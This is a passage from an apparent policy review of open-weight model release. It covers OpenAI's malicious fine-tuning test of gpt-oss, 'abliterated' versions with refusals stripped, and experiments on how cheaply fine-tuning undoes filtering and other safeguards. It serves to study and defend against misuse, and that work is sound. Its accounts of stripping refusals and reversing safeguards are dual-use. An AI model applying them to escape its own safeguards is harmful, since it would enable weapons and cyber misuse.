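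This objection applies to NTIA's third comparison, between future open models and those already in circulation. Developers may use a similar comparison, as OpenAI did when it measured gpt-oss against existing open models before releasing it. The comparison has a sensible basis, because a restriction cannot remove weights that people have already downloaded and can only prevent whatever the next model would add.

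The most obvious reply is to keep the baseline fixed. In the example, the regulator could keep comparing every release with the original 100 attacks and allow no more than 15 extra in total. The first three models would pass, but the fourth would fail because it would bring the total to 116. This approach is compatible with the framework of Kapoor and colleagues. Their second step is to assess the risk without any open models, and their fourth allows comparisons with other baselines, including hypothetical ones.

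A fixed baseline creates a different problem. Suppose the fourth developer is based abroad and publishes its model anyway. A fifth developer then proposes a model that can do nothing the fourth developer's model cannot. The new model would add no attacks but would fail the test because the total is already above the limit. Refusing it would protect nobody and deprive its users of the benefits. A regulator therefore needs to make two comparisons, one with a fixed date to see how much risk has built up, and one with the latest models to see whether stopping this release would do any good. If the accumulated risk is high and the release would add almost none, stronger defences will probably help more than another refusal.

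Officials could also use NTIA's thresholds to notice the build-up. A threshold for what open models can do, such as guiding a novice through most of the work on a dangerous pathogen, stays fixed even if each new model comes only slightly closer to it. Officials would have to set it in advance, though, and resist moving it once a popular model came close.

The increases may also not add up as neatly as they do in the example. Ten models that give the same advice aren't ten times as dangerous as one, and defenders may improve their filters between releases. This weakens the objection much more for phishing, where defenders can respond quickly, than for biological weapons.

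### Whom withholding delays

Groups vary greatly in what they can already do. A state intelligence agency may be able to steal a closed model's weights, while a volunteer who maintains free software may have no way to get anything comparable. Commey models this difference mathematically to work out whom a developer delays by withholding weights.

Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, look for a substitute if they can't get the model itself. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, the many people and organisations that protect their own or other people's systems, also look for substitutes. A substitute may come from theft, distillation, access through a middleman or another developer's release.

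Commey assumes that each group searches independently and succeeds at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ. In the main example, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year and wait about 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

If the developer releases the weights at once, everyone has the model. At time *t*, the release gives a group *q* × e^(−λ*t*) more capability than it would otherwise be expected to have, where *q* is how useful the model is to the group and e^(−λ*t*) is the probability that the group would still be without a substitute. With the rates above and equal usefulness, the release adds 0.39 units of capability to the adversaries after one year and 0.50 to the defenders. Withholding the weights would therefore have reduced the defenders' capability more than the adversaries'.

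The main result is that withholding a model gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. If the defenders are faster, withholding gives them the advantage. With a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, a release raises the adversaries' access by 0.82 after a year and the defenders' by only 0.22, because most defenders would have found a substitute anyway. Releasing a model that is far more useful for attack than for defence can also favour the adversaries, even when they find substitutes faster.

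None of this shows that releasing weights is better overall. Opportunistic attackers have almost no chance of getting a similar capability elsewhere, so a release gives them almost the full benefit of the model. Withholding weights delays these attackers most. It does least against a state that already has an equivalent model, and its only effect there may be to keep the tool from defenders. In that case, Commey would consider withholding justified only if the casual misuse and lasting damage it prevents outweigh the protection defenders lose.

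The same distinction helps explain why the signatories of the July letter and Amodei reached different conclusions. The signatories' example was cybersecurity, where many capable attackers can find substitutes and a great many defenders could use a model. The would-be biological attacker Amodei fears is more like Commey's opportunists and has few other ways to get the same help, so withholding the weights might be a real obstacle to that person and deprive defenders of little.

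Commey also considers a compromise in which selected defenders get the model first and the public gets the weights later. The head start is useful only if the defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute. In the main example, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. If the defenders are slow (a rate of 0.5) and the adversaries fast (a rate of 4), it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and even an unlimited head start would barely improve on that. A developer therefore can't judge how much a twelve-month head start would help without knowing how quickly the defenders can act.

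Commey compared the policies overall by running the calculation with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. Safeguards did well because they deter casual misuse, even though Commey assumed that sophisticated adversaries can remove them. Among the combinations in which casual misuse was most harmful, the share for controlled access rose to 38.2 per cent.

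These percentages depend on which combinations Commey chose to include, so they should not be read as the odds that each policy is right. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access came out best almost as often as safeguarded open weights (32.3 against 33.4 per cent). Every version also assumes that open weights bring larger everyday benefits than controlled access, which Commey calls part of the most consequential structural assumption. The calculation is more useful for showing what one would need to know to choose a policy than for making the choice.

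It also brings back the moving baseline, because each open release gives adversaries another possible substitute for the next closed model and so weakens the case for withholding it. A developer may be right that withholding its weights would achieve little, even if the earlier releases that made this true have together done a good deal of harm. Commey recommends reviewing release decisions whenever new foreign weights appear or the cost of running a model falls sharply.

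Such a review would need data that nobody has. Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured, including how long sophisticated adversaries take to find a substitute and how many attackers would be enabled only by a public release. NTIA's monitoring programme would have been an obvious place to start measuring them.

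## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before its release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, along with a study of how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger one. Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated the danger by reporting how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that refusal rates describe the model as released, whereas a determined attacker would alter it first. They worked at OpenAI and had the weights before release, so they used what they call *malicious fine-tuning*, altering the model to make it as capable of harm as they could, and then measured the result.

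### The attacker OpenAI imagined

The imagined attacker understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Wallace and colleagues also used OpenAI's own internal training methods, which a real attacker would not have.

OpenAI trained the model to comply with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and found that it kept its general ability, as measured by a science benchmark. OpenAI then made separate versions for biology and cybersecurity, giving each more training on specialist material in its field and practice in using tools such as a web browser.

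Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether either version would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research. The researchers did no malicious fine-tuning in this area because gpt-oss was far from High and they doubted that a little more training would change this.

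OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from the ordinary o3 by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Most misuse research before 2024 had not included a comparison with closed models.

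### What the altered model could do in biology

OpenAI ran four main biology tests of its own. In the table, "strong expert" means a scientist at the 80th percentile of those who took the same test.

| Test | Task | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | Above (experts about 20%) | Worse | Level with all three |
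| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | Above a strong expert (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | Below the median expert (42%) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished procedure | Below a strong expert (36.4%) | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

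The model was much better at answering questions than at working out why an experiment had failed. An untrained person with a written procedure would probably need help with failed experiments too.

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for the release version rather than the nearly finished one in the study, and it shows o3 ahead on that test too.

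The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon questions because it refused to answer. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. An attacker with much less money than they assumed might therefore get much of the same benefit.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. According to the study's summary, gpt-oss "underperforms" o3. It did so in OpenAI's own tests, but the difference is hard to see in SecureBio's four. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and manual attempts at misuse, according to OpenAI's model card, and found gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

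### What it could do in cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 of the easier challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The training improved the model's results by less than the margin of error. With 12 attempts allowed at each professional-level challenge, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3, according to the model card.

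An attacker can try more than 12 times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone privately searching published code for weaknesses, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, each requiring a chain of steps to attack. No model completed any of the attacks without help, although OpenAI rated four of the five as easy.

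The improvement was small because the ordinary gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and because browsing helped the altered model make progress only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as bad time management, mistakes with tools and abandoning a promising approach too early. Developers work hard to fix these weaknesses because they make a model less useful to everyone. A later model could therefore become much better at cyberattacks without anyone training it for that purpose.

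### The two reasons for releasing the weights

OpenAI's model card gives two conclusions in favour of release. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model nearly matched the altered model.

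The conclusion about High does not depend on which other open-weight models exist, but the conclusion about biology does. The biology conclusion would fail if the other open models disappeared, and it could hold even for a very dangerous model if an equally dangerous one were already available.

The comparison with o3 mainly supports the absolute conclusion, although it looks relative. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High, so a model that scored lower than o3 was presumably below High too. This inference holds only if OpenAI classified o3 correctly and the tests rank models by how dangerous they are. There was also little room for error. OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, and METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described o3 as close to the threshold.

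OpenAI's conclusion about how gpt-oss compared with other models changed during its work. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after Alibaba and Moonshot released them. According to the model card, these two models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly move the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished before their release, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger step, because SecureBio had found the altered version ahead of DeepSeek R1. SecureBio did not test the two newer models, so the comparison with them depends on OpenAI's own follow-up work.

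This is a small example of the moving baseline problem, which is why Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI used both kinds of evidence, which makes its case considerably stronger than the relative argument alone.

### What the test could have missed

Malicious fine-tuning gives an estimate of the worst case, but a better attacker might get more dangerous results from the model. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were basic, although other researchers had found that a model can perform better with more elaborate software that tracks and divides up its work. They also did not retrain the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Some of the test scores have margins of error several points wide.

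Other shortcuts made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the three open-weight models it was compared with. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they underestimated the worst cases of the other three, which also had no web browser in most of OpenAI's biology tests. The lead of gpt-oss is therefore probably exaggerated. This supports the conclusion about how gpt-oss compares with those models, but has no bearing on whether it could reach High.

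The assumed budget excluded some plausible cases. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the new weights. Someone with few resources could then download a model with abilities they could not have added themselves. OpenAI did not ask its reviewers to consider such a case.

A more fundamental limitation is that no novices took part. OpenAI defines High capability by how much a model helps people, but the study measured how well models answer questions. Most of the questions were harmless ones chosen to represent difficult steps in the work. A high score would not prove that a novice could carry out those steps in a laboratory with a model's help. A low score is better evidence of safety, but only if the questions cover the steps where a novice would get stuck.

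An open release can also carry risks beyond the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with methods similar to those it used for o3, so this risk seems worth checking, but the study did not cover it.

### Outside reviewers and the missing threshold

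OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered urgent. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test and built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that were not online and so could not have been in any model's training data.

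The reviewers had limited room to object, however. METR was to suggest only additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, and only ones OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days. The material it first received included results and transcripts from an altered version of a different model, o4-mini. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's public account of the work. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version, though it says its conclusions did not change.

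In one of its urgent requests, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, possible threats, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. The model card gives indicative thresholds for some individual tests, such as the 36.4 per cent on TroubleshootingBench, but does not specify how many of these a model must pass to count as High.

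METR reports that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a great deal seemed to depend on that test. One recommendation from the reviewers was to drop it from the thresholds because it captured the real difficulties of laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measured something the other tests did not. Both positions are reasonable, but without published criteria, nobody outside the company can tell what result would have stopped the release.

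Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI based its decision on a "moving target" and internal frameworks, without external oversight. The complaint about oversight is a little unfair to the outside reviewers, who improved the work, though they could only advise. Governments had not provided that oversight either. Zhang observes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, yet there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

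### Altered versions after the release

Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss, modified to remove its refusals, appeared after the release. This confirms the assumption behind OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning test that people would modify the released model. The refusal rates in OpenAI's model card don't apply to these versions.

The number of altered versions of gpt-oss does not show that OpenAI was wrong to release the model. Wallace and colleagues had expected people to remove the refusals, and based their conclusions on a version that had none. Stronger evidence against those conclusions would be a modified gpt-oss that clearly outperformed theirs in biology or cybersecurity, or an attack in which such a model made a real difference. The number does not show whether either exists, or how many people used the altered versions for harm. Many users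 presumably just wanted fewer refusals.

### What other developers published

Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without evaluations comparable to OpenAI's, according to Özcan and colleagues.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the model's cyber abilities and published a preliminary assessment (CAISI (2026)). They gave K3 a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the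 attacks.

The two agencies tested the version of K3 that Moonshot hosted, and their assessment mentions no malicious fine-tuning. This may matter little for cybersecurity, since the model attempted the tasks anyway, but it could matter much more for biology, which the assessment does not cover. TechInformed noted that Moonshot later published a technical report along with the weights.

Before Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer in August 2026, it published a detailed report on Muse Spark, a closed model. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the model's risks, Meta's risk thresholds, how the company decided to deploy the model and the security of the model's weights. A report like this cannot substitute for a worst-case test of Glimmer, because outsiders can freely fine-tune Glimmer but not Spark. When Glimmer launched, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's board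 was adopting a structure that would let it define safety criteria for evaluating releases (SiliconANGLE). Meta would still be setting its own threshold, as OpenAI had.

The K2-Horizon developers tested ordinary behaviour more extensively. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) reports tests of six open models, with Kimi K3 for comparison, on 88 sets of safety tasks, with 16,458 graded answers per model. The developers also tested K2-Horizon as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools, on 311 tasks that included malicious requests and instructions hidden in the material it was working with. These tests are useful to a company building a product on the model, but they measure how a model behaves when nobody has altered it, which is the approach Wallace and colleagues had criticised.

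The gpt-oss results now mainly show what one open-weight model could do in the summer of 2025. No model in that study could complete even an easy simulated network attack unaided, while K3 completed a much longer one a year later. The tests differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but capabilities have clearly increased. Closed models also improved. In April 2026, SecureBio found that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its question-based biology tests. The finding that gpt-oss performed below o3 was reassuring in August 2025, but it would offer little reassurance about an open-weight model that matched the best systems of 2026.

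Ruling out danger by testing has also become harder. In February 2026, Zhang reports, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluations it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can add safeguards to a closed model when it has such doubts. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High, and thought that developers would then need new methods, including ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

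## Experiments on safeguards that remain after download

A downloaded model comes without the filters its developer runs outside the model, and its refusals are easy to remove because refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Someone who wants to misuse a closed model has to find a prompt that gets past both the filters and the refusals, and each failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice and fix the weakness.

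With enough data and training, people can undo any safeguard in an open-weight model, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers can only hope to make this harder. They usually measure tamper resistance by how much training it takes to undo a safeguard, counted in steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples) or in tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). Of the several groups that have tried to increase tamper resistance, those that intervened during a model's original training have had the most success.

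### Leaving texts out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model resists tampering better if it never learned the dangerous material. EleutherAI, which took part in the work, explained in a blog post of the same name that even a model that refuses nothing is unlikely to help with a subject it knows nothing about.

The researchers did not use real instructions for making weapons. They chose what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, facts about subjects such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to what an attacker would need. They filtered the training data in two stages:

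1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects, and a simple program searched every training document for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90 per cent of the total, passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and separated those on the dangerous subjects from ordinary biology.

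The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training required.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained a baseline model on all the data. For one filtered model, they removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8 per cent of the main training set, without using the classifier. For another, they used the classifier in the last phase of training to keep some of the harmless documents. All the models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text (550 billion tokens), so any difference between them probably came from the missing documents.

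The test of biological knowledge, a standard set of four-option multiple-choice questions, also needed controls, because picking the longest option gave the right answer 46 per cent of the time. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

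Outside biology, the filtered models did about as well as the baseline on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance over that whole range, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge. This is useful because most people who adapt a model have no interest in biological weapons and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

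Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt. They had another model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. A web browser was one of the main reasons OpenAI's altered gpt-oss did better in biology.

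O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little in such cases, because the person could have searched for the same information. That may underestimate the model, which can also explain what it finds. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that knows no virology may also be bad at searching for it. They knew of no test of this in large models.

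The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. A developer could offer a filtered model to everyone but connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted users.

### Why methods applied after training hold up less well

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with Circuit Breaking, a method applied to a finished model. It trains small add-ons at several of the model's layers so that text on a dangerous subject produces scrambled intermediate numbers, while other text is processed much as before. Circuit Breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, and it kept models from using a dangerous passage in the prompt. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model, even on unrelated text.

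The likely reason is that the knowledge was still there. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research finding that fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. Further training can remove the wrapper much faster than it could teach the subject from scratch. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) supports this explanation. Researchers suppressed an ability in one model, then trained a second model to imitate the first. The second model copied the behaviour without acquiring the suppressed ability, and it relearned that ability about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The experiments used language and arithmetic tasks, so they are better evidence of why suppression fails than of what would happen with biological weapons knowledge.

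Combining Circuit Breaking with filtering worked best against most of the attacks, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

Outsiders have also repeatedly failed to confirm promising results for methods applied after training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which its developers described as the first such method to withstand their own rigorous attacks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison, partly because later tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but outside testers usually break even the best ones within several hundred training steps. *TamperBench* (2026) reports nine kinds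 of attack on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and concludes that current defences of this type are largely unsuccessful.

The same caution applies to filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues designed the attacks they tested on their own models. They say other attacks might well draw out more.

### Modular training

Filtering the training data withholds the same knowledge from a vaccine researcher as from a would-be attacker. A developer could train a second model on the full data, but few could afford to do this at the frontier. The research by AE Studio and Anthropic that Amodei mentioned in July 2026 is an attempt to get several differently filtered models from one training run.

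*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which adds a few extra neurons to every layer of a model and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, its general weights learn as usual. When it trains on virology, it can use its general weights to make predictions, but most of the learning goes into the virology module. Deleting that module after training removes most of what the model learned from the virology texts. In the main experiment, however, the general weights also learned from about half of the batches of sensitive text.

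Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights. The downloaded file would not contain them, so nobody could switch them back on. This open model would serve the general public, and the developer could keep the complete model closed, on its own servers, for the few vetted users who need the sensitive subjects. This arrangement is known as trusted access.

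*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar division between a filtered model for the public and a full model for trusted users, although both would be closed. It found that a developer could add the filtered-out material back fairly efficiently without retraining from scratch, so even ordinary filtering may not require two full training runs.

Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text on each subject. A score of 0.6 means that a model did as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through its training. In a small test with children's stories, a GRAM model scored 0.99 on stories about aliens when it kept the module for them and 0.61 on a topic whose module was deleted. A model that had never seen the deleted topic scored 0.65. The scores of 0.61 and 0.65 are well above zero because general knowledge of the language helps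 a great deal in predicting a story.

The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, with little loss elsewhere. When half of the training data had no subject labels, GRAM did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on the subjects it was meant to lose, compared with 0.85 for the filtered model. Coping with missing labels may be GRAM's most practical advantage, because real training data is never perfectly labelled.

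GRAM also worked in models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subjects. But Roland and colleagues add that the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms. The widening gap does not mean that larger models become safer, because an attacker benefits from whatever the model can still do.

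These experiments are a long way from a public release. Nobody has tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, or how a GRAM model performs on practical tasks. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### How much resistance is enough

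The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025) called *Deep Ignorance* "a major advance". O'Brien and colleagues were more careful, writing that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms because anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. Each of their attacks took only a few hours on two high-end chips.

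O'Brien and colleagues place more hope in the difficulty of obtaining the right data. The biology questions and texts used in the study came from a collection that cost over $200,000 to create and also covered other fields. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But an attacker may not need such a large or careful collection, and the researchers say that the relationship between the effort put into the data and the success of an attack is poorly understood.

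In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker who already had suitable data could undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. They also tested filtering in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data as a safeguard. In the largest models, filtering made predictions about mutations in viral proteins clearly worse but barely changed those about other proteins. Because the missing proteins are available in public databases, fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance for about $80 at most.

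The filter's effect was also uneven across virus families. Most of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions about the influenza family hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the average could easily think that the filter had weakened the model's predictions about every virus.

Another way to make dangerous knowledge harder to restore is to suppress it actively during training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Medical documents were filtered out of the training data, and after every 50 training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting some of them. In the largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to undo the suppression, compared with 0.10 million when the documents were only filtered out. The advantage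 over filtering alone grew with model size, from about three times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. By the end of the longest attacks, though, the method suppressed performance on medical exam questions no better than a finer-grained form of filtering.

By this measure, filtering alone lasted for about 100,000 tokens, but in *Deep Ignorance* it offered resistance up to about 300 million. The results are compatible because the researchers measured different things.

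| Experiment | What the model was meant not to know | Largest model | Text used in the attack | Test of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 305 million tokens | Answering questions about specialised facts |
| Roland and colleagues | Four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity | 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens | Predicting text on the subject |
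| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Up to about 1.3 billion tokens | Predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | As much as recovery took | Predicting medical papers as well as an unfiltered model |

A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers quickly but take longer to learn rare facts. The attack on GRAM used about one six-hundredth of the text used in *Deep Ignorance*, so the finding that GRAM resisted about as well as filtering applies only to an attacker with very little data.

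Casper and colleagues list the lack of a common measure of tamper resistance among the unsolved problems. Different researchers count steps, tokens, computing power or effort, and small differences in how they carry out an attack can change the results. Most have tested only fine-tuning, although people can alter a model in other ways. Any rule that required a minimum level of tamper resistance would first need an agreed way to measure it.

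### Removing knowledge and removing skill

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for biology because the relevant facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents. A model that has never read them cannot easily work them out. Filtering does much less against general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

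Filtering training data doesn't always work, even when the aim is to remove scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering of the gpt-oss training data was ineffective, and that filtering also failed in a study of narrower scientific topics. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how. It is also unclear how well filters work across many languages, or whether a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from documents that each look harmless.

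A method that reliably removed specific knowledge could also be used for censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment techniques can serve censors, points out that the same filters could remove a historical event or a political viewpoint. Users would have trouble noticing, because the model would lack the information rather than visibly refuse to share it. This gives developers a reason to publish at least the subjects they filter out. It is a weak argument against filtering weapons research, because censors can use the technique whether or not anyone uses it for safety.

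Cybersecurity is a much worse fit for these methods. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding of code as writing or repairing the program, and Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive skill as an open question. OpenAI's test supports this, because the altered gpt-oss was limited mainly by a lack of general skill, which no developer would want to filter out.

Attempts to remove programming knowledge from finished models have often done wider damage. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) found that existing methods left models practically unusable for writing code. Its own method avoided this, but it aimed to remove only particular pieces of code, such as copyrighted ones, while keeping the ability to program. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), an attempt to remove cybersecurity knowledge with one dataset caused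 a large drop in general ability. The problem may have been the dataset, since an automatically generated one worked about as well as expert-made ones.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a method that made a model much worse at answering questions about offensive cybersecurity, with minimal effect on its general performance and its knowledge of ordinary computing. GRAM also separated cybersecurity from the rest of a model's training. But the first result is about answering questions, and the second is about predicting research papers. They show that researchers can remove facts about hacking, but not that a model without those facts would be worse at breaking into a system, especially if it could look them up.

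How well filtering removes a dangerous ability depends on how much that ability relies on specific knowledge, which varies within both biology and computing. Working out why an experiment failed takes general reasoning as well as knowledge of viruses, so a model may keep that ability after filtering. Some cyberattacks depend on a specific fact, such as an obscure weakness in one kind of industrial equipment. Phishing requires little more than good writing, which no developer could remove from a language model and still have a useful product.

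A developer may be able to publish a model that is hard to adapt for biological weapons work but still useful for nearly everything else. No comparable option exists yet for hacking. A developer worried about a model's hacking ability would have to make the model worse at programming, which few users would accept, or delay publishing the weights until defenders have had time to prepare.

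## How far open models trail closed ones

How long defenders have to prepare depends largely on the *capability lag*, the time between a closed model first reaching an ability and an open-weight model reaching it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first estimate of this lag for hacking in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in UK AISI's private tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

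### How UK AISI measured the lag

UK AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, because each was possibly the best open model at hacking when it came out. For each, AISI looked for closed models that performed similarly and counted the months between the release dates.

For its short tests, UK AISI set the models 70 tasks in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites, and allowed five attempts at each. The easiest tasks needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

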